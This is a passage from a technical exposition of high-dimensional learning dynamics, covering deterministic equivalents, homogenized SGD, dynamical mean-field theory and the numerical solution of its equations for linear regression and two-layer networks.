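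For n/d = 2, c is ½ and the eigenvalues of K̂ range from 0.086 to 2.91, although every eigenvalue of K is 1. Gradient flow on the training loss shrinks the error along an eigenvector of K̂ with eigenvalue λ as e^(−λτ), where τ = γt is gradient-flow time. The time constants 1/λ therefore range from 0.34 to 11.7, whereas with unlimited data they would all be 1.

### The loss curve under gradient flow

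Label noise adds a constant force to gradient flow, which pulls the weights away from the teacher. Along an eigenvector of K̂ with eigenvalue λ, the initial error is multiplied by e^(−λτ), while the error due to noise grows to a variance of (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−λτ))²/λ. Adding these up over the spectrum for K = I gives

r(τ) = r(0) ∫ e^(−2λτ) ρ(λ) dλ + cσ² ∫ [(1 − e^(−λτ))²/λ] ρ(λ) dλ.

With n/d = 2 and r(0) = σ² = 1, the excess risk falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.42 near τ = 1.25, then rises to 0.82 at τ = 10 and slowly approaches 1, so overfitting eventually cancels all the benefit of training. The late rise is slow because small eigenvalues have the longest time constants and the largest noise error. The final approach to 1 has a time constant of 11.7. Without label noise, the risk would decay at twice that rate because it is the square of the error.

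For n > d the final excess risk is σ²/(n/d − 1), whatever the starting weights. It becomes large as n approaches d, which matters most at long training times. Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated gradient flow at d = 1,000 for several values of n/d, and the loss curves closely followed the theory. They also split the final risk into variance and bias, where bias is the error of the weights averaged over many data sets. For n > d the bias vanishes, so the final excess risk is all variance, and averaging students trained on independent data sets would remove it.

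If K is not the identity, we need to know which directions the data have resolved as well as the eigenvalues of K̂. The same argument, applied to the matrix instead of its trace, gives the deterministic equivalent

z(K̂ + z)⁻¹ ≃ κ(K + κ)⁻¹, where κ(1 − (1/n) Tr[K(K + κ)⁻¹]) = z.

The sign ≃ means that when both sides are multiplied by any fixed matrix of bounded size, their traces are equal in the limit. The individual entries of the two sides can still differ.

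The formula applies directly to ridge regression, which adds the penalty ½z‖w‖² to the training loss. Without label noise, the remaining weight error is −z(K̂ + z)⁻¹w⋆. In a direction where K has eigenvalue λ, the student therefore fails to learn, on average, a fraction κ/(λ + κ) of the teacher's component. It learns most of the component when λ is well above κ and little of it when λ is well below κ. With finite data, κ is always larger than z, as if the penalty were stronger. When d > n, κ stays positive even as z goes to zero.

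Gradient flow has no ridge penalty, but a Fourier transform expresses it in terms of resolvents. The matrix e^(−K̂τ) is the integral of e^(iωτ)(K̂ + iω)⁻¹ over all frequencies ω, divided by 2π. The term iω acts as an imaginary ridge penalty, and the same equivalent applies to it.

### Multi-pass SGD and homogenized SGD

Multi-pass SGD combines both effects: the gradient-flow part depends on the sample covariance, and the choice of example at each step adds noise. Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *SGD in the Large*, proved that the training loss L then also follows a Volterra equation. In the present notation it is

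L(t) = L_gf(γt) + γ² ∫₀ᵗ (1/d) Tr(K̂²e^(−2γK̂(t−s))) L(s) ds,

where L_gf is the training loss under gradient flow. (They write the step size as γ/n and count time in passes over the data.) The equation has the same form as the one-pass equation because, once the data set is fixed, SGD draws independent examples from it, just as one-pass SGD draws them from the full distribution. The proof needs more care, since n fixed points are far from Gaussian.

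The 2021 theorem requires the data matrix to have the same distribution after any rotation on either side. It allows batches of up to about n^(1/5) examples, and the batch size does not appear in the limit if time is measured by the number of examples processed. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) replaced the rotation requirement with conditions on resolvents, which essentially prevent any single example from dominating an eigenvector. It also extended the result to the test loss, which equals the gradient-flow test loss plus an integral like the one above, with K̂² replaced by KK̂. The factor L(s) is still the training loss, because errors on the training examples generate the noise.

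For isotropic data with n > d and constant γ < 2, their formulas give a final excess risk of

σ²[c/(1 − c) + γ(1 − c)/(2 − γ)].

The first part comes from overfitting that gradient flow would also produce, and the second from SGD noise. For n/d = 2 and γ = 1, they are σ² and ½σ², respectively. As n/d grows, the first part vanishes and the second approaches γσ²/(2 − γ), the final excess risk of one-pass SGD.

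Reusing data can still help when there is little of it. Collins-Woodfin and Paquette compared one-pass and multi-pass SGD at d = 2,000. On small data sets, multi-pass SGD reached a much lower risk because one-pass SGD must stop after n steps. Multi-pass SGD did slightly worse on large data sets.

Both Volterra equations are easiest to derive from homogenized SGD, a continuous random process that has the same limiting loss. In the one-pass case its weight error V follows

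dV = −γKV dt + γ√((r + σ²)/d) K^(1/2) dB,

where B is d-dimensional Brownian motion and r = V·KV. The covariance of the noise per unit of time is (γ²/d)(r + σ²)K, exactly the source term in the equation for Σ. For multi-pass training, K̂ replaces K in the noise, twice the training loss replaces r + σ², and the drift becomes the gradient of the training loss.

The approximation is in the noise covariance. For a fixed data set, the exact covariance of an SGD gradient is the average of eᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples, where eᵢ is the error on example i, minus the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. Homogenized SGD drops the subtracted term and replaces the average of eᵢ²xᵢxᵢᵀ with the average of eᵢ² times K̂, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. All directions then interact through a single number, the training loss, which makes the process solvable.

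Older approximations by a stochastic differential equation keep the exact covariance but require the step size to go to zero. Their guarantees cover a portion of training that shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. Homogenized SGD becomes more accurate as the dimension grows, with γ fixed. It matches SGD only in quadratic statistics such as the two losses, and Paquette and colleagues do not expect the weight vectors of the two processes to be close.

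The theory was also tested on MNIST images of handwritten digits, which violate its assumptions. The task was linear regression on 2,000 random nonlinear features of 4,000 images. A single run of SGD followed the predicted training and test losses at several learning rates. The predictions used the actual feature matrix, so the experiment tested the theory's treatment of SGD noise more than its random-matrix formulas for the spectrum.

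### Two resolvents for the test loss

Under gradient flow without label noise, the excess risk on new examples is

r(τ) = v₀·e^(−K̂τ)Ke^(−K̂τ)v₀,

where v₀ is the initial weight error. If K = I, the two exponentials combine into e^(−2K̂τ), and one resolvent is enough. In general K and K̂ do not commute, so K stays trapped between them. After a Fourier transform in each time variable, the expression contains the product

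(K̂ + z)⁻¹K(K̂ + z′)⁻¹.

The training loss avoids this difficulty because it has K̂ in the middle, which commutes with both exponentials.

It is tempting to replace each resolvent with its own deterministic equivalent, but this gives the wrong answer. Both resolvents contain the same random data, and their fluctuations are correlated. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derived the correction. For K in the middle, the result is

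zz′(K̂ + z)⁻¹K(K̂ + z′)⁻¹ ≃ κκ′(K + κ)⁻¹K(K + κ′)⁻¹ / (1 − Γ),

Γ = (1/n) Tr[K²(K + κ)⁻¹(K + κ′)⁻¹],

where κ′ belongs to z′ as κ belongs to z. The numerator is what separate replacement would give, and the factor 1/(1 − Γ) accounts for the shared data.

The factor can be large. When K = I, n/d = 2, and z and z′ are close to zero, the average of 1/λ² over the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum is 8, but separate replacement gives 4. Here Γ = ½, so the correction doubles the estimate to the correct value of 8.

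The matrix in the middle need not be K. If the test inputs have a different covariance K′ from the training inputs, K′ takes its place, and a slightly longer formula gives the loss under the changed distribution. With label noise, the same theory gives the long-time limit of gradient flow from w = 0:

r + σ² = [κ² w⋆·K(K + κ)⁻²w⋆ + σ²] / (1 − Γ),

with κ and Γ evaluated as z and z′ go to zero. The variance due to the finite data set therefore amplifies both the unlearned signal and the label noise.

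### Random features and scaling laws

A random-feature model has a second source of randomness. It first passes the input through a fixed random d × p matrix F, whose entries have variance 1/p, and then trains p weights u on the resulting features. Its output is x·Fu, so the effective weight vector is w = Fu. The model is still linear, but p now limits its size separately from the number of inputs and examples. Under gradient flow and without label noise, the error follows

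dv/dτ = −FFᵀK̂v.

The matrices FFᵀ and K̂ do not commute, so their product is not symmetric, and the test loss can rise during training even without label noise. In ordinary linear regression with isotropic inputs and noiseless labels, the test loss always falls. Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the isotropic case. For p < n and p < d, the final excess risk is (1 − p/d)/(1 − p/n) times its initial value. With p = d/2, this ratio is 0.5 for unlimited data, 0.67 for n = 2d and 1 for n = d, where training gives no net improvement. At p = n < d, the excess risk grows without bound, like √τ.

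Atanasov and colleagues extended the two-point formula to this model by averaging over the data first and then over the features. Each average raises the threshold κ:

z = κ(1 − (1/n) Tr[K(K + κ)⁻¹])(1 − (1/p) Tr[K(K + κ)⁻¹]).

The number of examples and the number of features appear symmetrically in this equation, so a shortage of either has the same effect on κ. The variance terms in the full test loss depend differently on the two numbers, so the loss is not symmetric in them. The same paper derives the noise kernels for SGD on a finite data set, which combine with the gradient-flow terms to give complete training and test curves.

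Researchers use these formulas to explain neural scaling laws, the power-law decline of a network's loss as data, model size or training time increases. Suppose K has eigenvalues λⱼ = j^(−a) with a > 1, and the target's variance beyond the first k directions falls like k^(−aχ). By time τ, gradient flow has learned the directions with λⱼτ above about 1, which are the first τ^(1/a). The unlearned part of the target contributes an excess risk of order τ^(−χ).

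Finite data impose a different limit. After long training, κ solves Tr[K(K + κ)⁻¹] = n, which makes κ of order n^(−a). For a = 2 and n = 1,000, κ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the size of the 637th eigenvalue. The data thus resolve a number of directions proportional to n, and the remaining excess risk is of order n^(−aχ). The same argument for p features gives p^(−aχ). Bordelon and Pehlevan combine the limits for time and data into the approximation

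excess risk ≈ C₁τ^(−χ) + C₂n^(−aχ).

This sum of power laws has the same form as the "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models. The sum leaves out terms that depend on both τ and n, which come from the variance between data sets.

We can use such a sum to decide how to divide a computing budget between p and τ. In one-pass training the data limit disappears, leaving the terms τ^(−χ) and p^(−aχ), and training takes computation roughly proportional to pτ. For a large budget, the excess risk is lowest when the two terms are comparable, so τ should grow like p^a. The excess risk then falls like the budget to the power −aχ/(1 + a). For a = 2 and χ = ½ that power is −1/3, so halving the risk takes eight times as much computation. This calculation ignores SGD noise, which can make the exponents worse under some conditions, as Atanasov and colleagues point out.

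Other spectra give differently shaped curves. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, many kernel methods have about d^k directions for polynomials of degree k, each with an eigenvalue of order d^(−k). Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the loss then falls in separate stages. When n and τ are both of order d^k, the student is learning the degree-k part of the target. It has already learned the lower-degree parts, and the higher-degree parts act as additional label noise. Each stage can have its own overfitting peak and optimal stopping time.

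### Why intrinsic dimension governs accuracy

All these equations require that no single direction matter much, which may not hold for power-law spectra. The squared length of a Gaussian input has mean Tr(K) and variance 2 Tr(K²). Its relative variance is therefore at most 2/D, where D = Tr(K)/λ_max is the intrinsic dimension and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of K. D equals d for isotropic inputs but can be far smaller. With d = 10,000 and λⱼ = 1/j, D is only 9.8, and the standard deviation of the squared length is 19 percent of its mean, compared with 1.4 percent for isotropic inputs.

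The intrinsic dimension D also determines whether we could safely drop the term 2KΣK. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, this term slows the decay of the squared error by the fraction γλ/d. The loss converges only if γ Tr K/d is below 2, so this fraction is below 2/D in every direction. For isotropic inputs, the fraction is γ/d, the same small correction found in the exact recursion.

One of the two copies of KΣK comes from squaring the average update and would disappear in the limit of small steps. The other comes from the fourth moments of the Gaussian input. Atanasov and colleagues drop this second copy and justify doing so in two cases. If many eigenvalues are of similar size, it is of order 1/d compared with the noise term they keep. If the eigenvalues decay quickly, it is negligible in the many directions with small eigenvalues, because it is quadratic in λ while the noise term they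 keep is linear.

The second argument does not apply to the leading directions. For λⱼ = j^(−2), the intrinsic dimension approaches 1.64 as d grows. At γ Tr K/d = 1, the full term weakens the decay in the first direction by 61 percent. Reducing the step size a hundredfold lowers this to 0.6 percent, but increasing d with γ Tr K/d fixed leaves it near 61 percent.

One of the 2022 results of Paquette and colleagues assumes that Tr K = 1 and that the largest eigenvalue is at most of order 1/√d, so the intrinsic dimension must grow at least as fast as √d. Power laws with a > 1 violate this condition. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that the mean-field equations are no longer exact for these power laws, although they become more accurate as the number of examples grows. Their simulations of one-pass SGD on power-law features still agreed well with the predicted average curves. It is therefore best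 to plot the gap between theory and simulation against D as well as d. If D has stopped growing, a gap that persists as d increases may mean that the model never approached the high-dimensional limit.

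## Deriving the equations when training data are reused

Resolvents describe training on a fixed data set when the model is linear, because the same sample covariance K̂ then governs every step. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) also covers models with no such fixed matrix, such as two-layer networks and logistic classifiers. It follows one typical weight and one typical training example, and replaces the effect of all the others with random noise and terms that depend on the past of the training run.

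### Why a new Gaussian average is no longer valid

The simplest setting is full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all n examples. Let eᵢ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the student's output. For the squared loss this is the student's error, as before. One step replaces w with

w − (η/n) Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ.

The step size η stays fixed as n and d grow. It corresponds to γn/d in the earlier notation, since one step now replaces n steps on single examples. Each step advances gradient-flow time τ by η.

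Suppose first that each step used n new examples. As in one-pass SGD, the outputs w·xᵢ would then be Gaussian, and we could predict the next step from the current weights alone. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022) work through this case in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* before turning to reused data. Apart from any pull toward a teacher, each step multiplies every weight by a common factor and adds Gaussian noise independent of all earlier noise. Their equation matched a single simulated run almost perfectly with only n = 50 and d = 100.

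When training reuses the same examples, this description fails at the second step, because example i's own term in the first update has already shifted the model's output on that example by −(η/n)eᵢ‖xᵢ‖², or about −(ηd/n)eᵢ. Each coordinate j contributes −(η/n)eᵢxᵢⱼ² to this shift, which is of order 1/n, but these contributions all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling.

Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method*, build a proof on this observation. They expand each weight in powers of xᵢⱼ, the single data entry that links that weight directly to example i. The leading term does not contain that entry, and summing it over the coordinates gives the familiar Gaussian output. The first-order term gives the missing correction, which depends on the errors at earlier steps. The higher-order terms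 together are of order 1/√n.

### The cavity method on a random symmetric matrix

Physicists usually find this correction with the cavity method, which singles out one coordinate and calculates how the rest of the system reacts to it. Bordelon and Pehlevan introduce it on the linear system

dh/dτ = −Mh + j(τ).

Here h has d coordinates, and M is a symmetric matrix whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/d and independent apart from the symmetry. The vector j is an external push, which we set to zero at the end. (They write N for d and t for τ.) Let the coordinates start at random values with mean square 1, independently of M. Two functions of two times describe the system:

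C(τ, s) = (1/d) Σᵢ hᵢ(τ)hᵢ(s),

R(τ, s) = (1/d) Σᵢ ∂hᵢ(τ)/∂jᵢ(s).

The correlation function C measures how similar the state at time τ is to the state at time s. The response function R measures how much a small push on a coordinate at time s changes that coordinate at the later time τ.

Now add one more coordinate, h₀, and let aᵢ/√d be the matrix entry that couples it to coordinate i. The aᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Coordinate i now feels an extra push of −aᵢh₀/√d. Because the system is linear, its new path is exactly

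h̃ᵢ(τ) = hᵢ(τ) − (1/√d) Σⱼ ∫ Rᵢⱼ(τ, s) aⱼ h₀(s) ds,

where hᵢ is the path without the new coordinate, and Rᵢⱼ(τ, s) is the effect on coordinate i at time τ of a push on coordinate j at time s. Each of the old coordinates changes by an amount of order 1/√d. These changes are small, but the new coordinate feels all d of them at once. Its own equation is

dh₀/dτ = −(1/√d) Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ(τ) + (1/d) Σᵢⱼ ∫ aᵢRᵢⱼ(τ, s)aⱼ h₀(s) ds,

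apart from the coupling of h₀ to itself, which vanishes as d grows.

The first sum is the noise term. The paths hᵢ do not depend on the couplings aᵢ, because we calculated them without the new coordinate. The sum is therefore Gaussian, and its covariance between times τ and s is C(τ, s). The second sum is the memory term. The product aᵢaⱼ has mean 1 when i = j and mean 0 otherwise, so the double sum concentrates on the average of the diagonal responses, with fluctuations of order 1/√d. In the limit,

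dh₀/dτ = u(τ) + ∫₀^τ R(τ, s) h₀(s) ds,

where u is a Gaussian process with covariance C.

Nothing distinguishes h₀ from the other coordinates, so in the limit they all behave like independent copies of it. We can drop the subscript and replace averages over coordinates with averages over the randomness of a single one:

C(τ, s) = E[h(τ)h(s)], R(τ, s) = E[∂h(τ)/∂u(s)].

This closes the equations, because C and R determine the law of h, which determines C and R. Bordelon and Pehlevan also derive the same equations by a path integral, which averages over the whole matrix at the start instead of adding a coordinate.

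To solve for R, differentiate the equation for h with respect to a push at time s:

∂R(τ, s)/∂τ = ∫ₛ^τ R(τ, s′)R(s′, s) ds′, with R(s, s) = 1.

The solution depends only on the lag τ − s, so write R(τ) for R(τ, 0). The Laplace transform φ(z) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−zτ)R(τ) dτ turns the integral into a product, and the equation becomes

zφ − 1 = φ².

We also know R directly, because a push at time zero evolves as e^(−Mτ). Hence R(τ) is (1/d) Tr e^(−Mτ), and φ(z) is (1/d) Tr (M + z)⁻¹, the averaged resolvent of M. The root of the quadratic that vanishes at large z is φ = ½(z − √(z² − 4)). Evaluating it just beside z = −λ in the complex plane, as for the Marchenko–Pastur law, gives the density of eigenvalues

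ρ(λ) = √(4 − λ²)/(2π) for λ between −2 and 2.

This is Wigner's semicircle law, so the cavity equations pass the test.

The memory term accounts for half of the early growth in a coordinate's mean square. At time τ, the mean square is the average of e^(−2λτ) over the semicircle, and its expansion in τ begins 1 + 2τ². In the equation for h, the noise contributes τ² of this growth and the memory contributes the other τ².

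The memory term exists because h₀ acts on coordinate i, and coordinate i acts back on h₀, with the same coefficient aᵢ. If the two coefficients were independent, their product would average to zero and only the noise would remain. If they had opposite signs, the memory term would change sign, and the response would oscillate instead of growing.

### The equations for a data set

In supervised learning, the random matrix is the n × d data matrix X, which links weights to examples rather than to one another. Each entry xᵢⱼ is used twice in every step. It multiplies weight j in the output on example i, and then multiplies the error on example i in the update of weight j. We therefore need two cavity calculations, one that adds an example and one that adds a weight.

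When a new example x₀ is added to the training set, its error e₀(s) at step s moves the weights by −(η/n)e₀(s)x₀, and later steps shrink or enlarge that movement. The output on x₀ at step k is therefore the output of a student that never trained on x₀, plus a sum over the example's past errors. Adding a new weight slightly changes the outputs on all n examples, which changes the errors that later update the weight. The weight's updates therefore contain Gaussian noise, from the errors that would have occurred without it, and a memory term that depends on its past values.

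Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, give the resulting equations for two-layer networks. For a student with a single weight vector, and with c = d/n, they become

r(k) = z(k) − cη Σₛ R_θ(k, s) e(s),

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η Σₛ R_e(k, s) θ(s) − η R_e(k, ⋆) θ⋆ + η u(k).

The first sum runs over the steps before k, and the second also includes k itself. The symbols have the following meanings:

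| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ(k), θ⋆ | a typical weight of the student at step k, and the teacher's weight in the same position, both multiplied by √d |
| r(k) | the student's output on a typical training example |
| e(k) | the derivative of the loss at the output r(k) |
| z(k), z⋆ | the outputs of student and teacher on an input that played no part in training; jointly Gaussian, with the same covariances as θ(k) and θ⋆ |
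| u(k) | Gaussian noise with covariance c C_e(k, s) between steps k and s |
| C_θ(k, s), C_e(k, s) | the correlation functions E[θ(k)θ(s)] and E[e(k)e(s)] |
| R_θ(k, s) | the response of the weight at step k to noise at step s: (1/η) E[∂θ(k)/∂u(s)] |
| R_e(k, s) | the response of e(k) to a change in the output at step s: E[∂e(k)/∂z(s)] |
| R_e(k, ⋆) | the response of e(k) to a change in the teacher's output, which acts through the label: E[∂e(k)/∂z⋆] |

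In a network with p hidden units, θ, r and e become vectors of length p, and the correlation and response functions become matrices.

Each step requires only quantities from earlier steps, so the definitions are not circular. Suppose we know the law of θ up to step k. Its correlations give the law of z(k), the first equation gives r(k), and the loss gives e(k). Averaging over e then gives C_e and R_e up to step k, and with them the law of u(k). The second equation then gives θ(k+1), so we know the law of θ up to step k+1 and can repeat the procedure.

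Two steps of linear regression are easy to do by hand. Take w = 0 at the start, σ² = 1, n = 2d and η = ½, so that cη = ¼. If θ stands for the weight error w − w⋆ instead of w, and z for the corresponding output, the term with θ⋆ disappears. At the start C_θ(0, 0) = 1 and e(0) = z(0) − ε, so C_e(0, 0) = 2 and u(0) has variance 1. The first update is

θ(1) = ½θ(0) + ½u(0),

and the excess risk C_θ(1, 1) falls from 1 to ½. On a training example the error is now

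e(1) = z(1) − ε − ¼e(0).

Its mean square is 0.875, compared with 1.5 on a new example. The term −¼e(0) also makes R_e(1, 0) equal to −¼, which enters the next update:

θ(2) = ½θ(1) + ⅛θ(0) + ½u(1).

The term ⅛θ(0) slows the learning. The first step already reduced the errors on these examples, so they change the weights less than new examples would. The noise is also correlated across steps, since u(1) has covariance ½ with u(0). The excess risk after two steps is 0.4375, which agrees with an average over the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. With n new examples at the second step, it would have been 0.3125.

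Over the two steps, the training loss falls from 1 to 0.44 and then to 0.35, and the test loss falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.72.

### What the theorems cover

In *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021) proved the DMFT equations for gradient flow on the training loss and for a wider class of flows. As n and d grow with n/d fixed, the distribution of the d weight trajectories in one run converges to the law of the single trajectory θ, and the distribution of the n outputs converges to the law of r. They also proved that the equations have exactly one solution, which is not obvious because the equations contain averages over their own solution.

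Their proof splits the flow into small steps and rewrites them as approximate message passing, an algorithm that subtracts the memory term at every step, which keeps its outputs Gaussian. Mathematicians already knew the limit of this algorithm. Because the proof works with discrete steps, the theory also applies to gradient descent with a fixed step size η. Dandi and colleagues later derived the discrete-time equations directly with the cavity method.

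Gerbelot and colleagues treated SGD in which each example joins the batch with a fixed probability at every step, so the batch size is proportional to n and to d. In the equations, a random variable equal to 0 or 1 multiplies e(k), so an example adds to its memory only at the steps that use it. Their proof conditions on the products of X with the earlier weights and errors. Given those products, the part of X they don't determine is distributed as in a new Gaussian matrix. This part produces the noise, and the part they determine produces the memory. The theorem also covers momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one.

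Both theorems assume that the number of steps stays fixed as d grows, so they don't cover small-batch SGD. With ten examples per step, a fixed number of steps would use a vanishing fraction of the data, so the number of steps must grow in proportion to d. Nishiyama and Imaizumi handled this case by replacing SGD with stochastic gradient flow, a continuous process whose average motion and noise covariance match those of SGD to leading order. In their equations, the memory term for each example includes Brownian noise as well as that example's past errors.

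| Result | Method | Batch size | Derivative of the loss | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celentano and colleagues | gradient flow and gradient descent | all n examples | it and its first derivatives change at a bounded rate | any fixed τ |
| Gerbelot and colleagues | SGD and momentum methods | a fixed fraction of n | differentiable; may grow like a polynomial | any fixed number of steps |
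| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | stochastic gradient flow | much smaller than n | it and its first two derivatives change at a bounded rate | fixed τ, up to a limit T⋆ if the loss derivative is nonlinear |

Phase retrieval with the squared loss has a cubic derivative, which the conditions in the first and third rows exclude and those in the second allow. The conditions on the data also differ. Gerbelot and colleagues need Gaussian inputs but allow correlated coordinates. The other two results require independent entries with mean zero, equal variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, but the entries need not be Gaussian.

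The limit T⋆ comes from the proof that the equations have a solution. Nishiyama and Imaizumi estimate that T⋆ is at least of order (n/d)²/(γ²M⁷p²), where M bounds the derivatives in the table and p is the number of weight vectors. Doubling γ therefore cuts the guaranteed time to a quarter. They expect the solution to exist for all times and have proved this for losses whose derivative is linear in the output, as in linear regression.

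Fan and Wang proved a limit for small-batch SGD itself. It holds for any batch size that grows more slowly than n, provided the derivative of the loss is bounded. In their equations, an example's memory changes in random jumps instead of continuously, with one jump each time SGD draws the example. The two limits therefore differ, but both approach gradient flow when the step size is small.

In all these results, the time horizon stays fixed while d goes to infinity. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) notes that existing theorems of this kind cover a constant number of gradient-descent steps, or a number that grows very slowly. A theorem for τ = 10 therefore does not cover a student that takes time of order log d to find the teacher.

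### Gains and costs compared with one-pass equations

DMFT gives separate training and test curves. The test loss is the average loss at the output z(k), and the training loss is the average loss at r(k), which differs from z(k) only by the sum over past errors. This sum is absent in one-pass training. Nishiyama and Imaizumi compared both curves with SGD for logistic regression, using d = 1,024, n = 2,048 and batches of ten. The predicted fractions of misclassified training and test examples agreed well with averages over ten runs at several step sizes. Their theorem does not cover this experiment, because the labels were signs, which are not smooth enough.

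The gap between the training and test loss curves can be large. Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron on phase retrieval with d = 5,000 and n = 17.5d. At first the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value, because the neuron was fitting the examples without learning the teacher. An equation for the test loss alone would show almost no change during this stage.

The equations also describe individual weights, whereas the overlaps q and m contain only sums over all of them. In the regression example above, a student weight after two steps is 0.625 times the teacher's weight plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.54/√d. If many of the teacher's weights are zero, we can use this to calculate how many of the corresponding student weights will exceed a given threshold. We can also split the excess risk of 0.44 into a bias of 0.14 and a variance of 0.30.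 The same equations cover penalties that act on each weight separately, although the weights may then no longer be Gaussian.

Reusing data can even help a student find the teacher. For the target y = z⋆³ + z⋆² − 3z⋆ − 1, the average of yz⋆ is zero, so a one-pass student with a single neuron, the squared loss and no initial overlap is not pulled toward the teacher on average. With reused data, r(1) contains e(0), which contains the label, so for a nonlinear student e(1) can contain y². The average of y²z⋆ is 12, so the response R_e(1, ⋆) can be non-zero, which pulls the weights toward the teacher at the second step.

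Montanari and Wang describe the general rule that a fixed number of full-batch steps can find a single teacher vector if some function of the label correlates with the teacher's output. In phase retrieval no such function exists, because z⋆ and −z⋆ give the same label. For this case, they use the DMFT equations to prove that the student's overlap with the teacher stays zero in the limit after any fixed number of steps.

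The memory matters less as n/d grows. Celentano and colleagues estimate that under gradient flow the noise u is of order √(d/n) and the memory terms are of order d/n. At n = 100d, √(d/n) is 10 percent and d/n is 1 percent. As n/d goes to infinity, the noise and the memory terms both disappear, leaving gradient flow on the test loss. In the same limit, the small-batch equations of Nishiyama and Imaizumi also lose their memory terms but keep the gradient noise, which recovers the one-pass theory. For linear regression, their equations reduce to the Volterra equations at any value of n/d.

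DMFT has many more unknowns than one-pass theory, which for a single neuron needs only the current values of q and m. Its correlation and response functions have an entry for every pair of steps, so after 1,000 steps each function has about half a million entries, or p² times as many for a network with p hidden units. The amount of computation does not depend on n or d, but it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps. With a nonlinear loss, r(k) is no longer Gaussian, and the averages that define C_e and R_e usually have to be estimated by random sampling, which adds numerical error.

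## Solving the equations and comparing them with simulations

Most of the limiting equations have no closed-form solution, so we solve them numerically. A gap between theory and simulation can therefore come from the solver's error as well as from the finite dimension d. We can tell the two apart because the solver's error depends on its time grid and sample size but not on d.

### Differential and Volterra equations

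A one-pass problem with a few overlaps gives a few ordinary differential equations. A standard adaptive solver, which shortens its steps where the solution changes quickly, solves them in seconds. If tightening its tolerance tenfold does not visibly change the curve, the time-stepping error is negligible. This check does not detect a bad starting point or errors in the averages on the right-hand side, which require numerical integration for many activation functions. A solver that starts exactly at an unstable fixed point either stays there or leaves because of rounding error, at a time unrelated to training.

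For a Volterra equation, we replace the integral with a sum over earlier grid points and calculate the loss one point at a time. For one-pass regression with K = I, γ = 1, no label noise and r(0) = 1, the exact solution is e^(−t), so r(1) is 0.3679. If the sum uses the value at the left end of each interval, a grid spacing of 0.1 gives 0.3510 and a spacing of 0.05 gives 0.3591, so halving the spacing roughly halves the error. The trapezoid rule, which averages the values at the two ends, has errors of 0.0003 and 0.00008, so halving the spacing divides the error by four. For multi-pass regression, Nishiyama and Imaizumi note that only the training loss requires this procedure. Once the training loss is known, the test loss follows by direct integration.

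### Solving the DMFT equations

DMFT is harder because its unknowns are functions of two times. Roy, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems*, developed a general numerical method and tested it on the Lotka–Volterra model of interacting species. For training with reused data, and in the notation of the previous section, this kind of method works as follows:

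1. Guess C_θ and R_θ at every pair of grid times.
2. Draw M random paths of the output z, calculate r along each path, and average to get C_e and R_e.
3. Draw M random paths of the noise u, calculate θ along each path, and average to get new values of C_θ and R_θ.
4. Move the old values part of the way toward the new ones, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

The partial move in step 4, called damping, keeps the estimates from oscillating. Nishiyama and Imaizumi used 8,000 paths and a grid spacing of 0.05, and moved 80 percent of the way each time. Their estimates converged in about ten rounds. Gerbelot and colleagues drew more than 2,500 paths per round. The first guess can be crude. In *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021) began by assuming that the overlap with the teacher never changes and that there is no response.

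We can also solve the equations one time point at a time, in order, as in the two-step example of the previous section. This needs no initial guess. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) recommends this procedure as the more stable one. Its implementation factors the whole noise covariance again at every step, which takes order N⁴ operations for N time points. Adding one row to the previous factor instead would reduce this to order N³.

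| Equations and method | Memory | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations for a few overlaps | a few numbers | order N |
| Volterra equation | order N | order N² |
| DMFT with explicit formulas for the averages | order N² | order N³ |
| DMFT with M sampled paths | order N² | order MN³ per round |

Sampling takes a lot of computation because each path has its own response at every pair of times, and each response is a sum over the times in between. Long runs also need a lot of memory. With a spacing of 0.05, reaching time 1,000 takes 20,000 points, so a single two-time function has 400 million entries and takes up 3.2 gigabytes. Doubling the time span multiplies the memory by four and the computation by at least eight.

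A uniform grid wastes most of these points, because the functions usually change fastest when the two times are close together. *DYNAMITE* (Lang, Citro and colleagues, 2026) uses a fine grid where the functions change quickly and a coarse one elsewhere, interpolates between the points, and periodically discards some of the stored past values. On spin-glass models it reached times of order 10⁷, whereas earlier calculations on uniform grids had reached only about 10³. The method needs explicit formulas for the memory terms, which are not available for general nonlinear networks.

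### Separating solver error from finite-size error

A linear model is a good first test of a DMFT solver because the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives the exact answer without simulation. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) instead compares its solver with simulated linear regression and reports excellent agreement.

Nonlinear models usually have no exact answer to check a solver against, so we have to test it by refining the grid. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe such a test. They approximate the network's errors, as functions of the weights, by Gaussian random functions with the same mean and covariance. The DMFT averages then have explicit formulas, so the solver needs no sampling. The solver uses the Euler method, which treats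 every rate of change as constant between grid points, so they expect an error proportional to the grid spacing.

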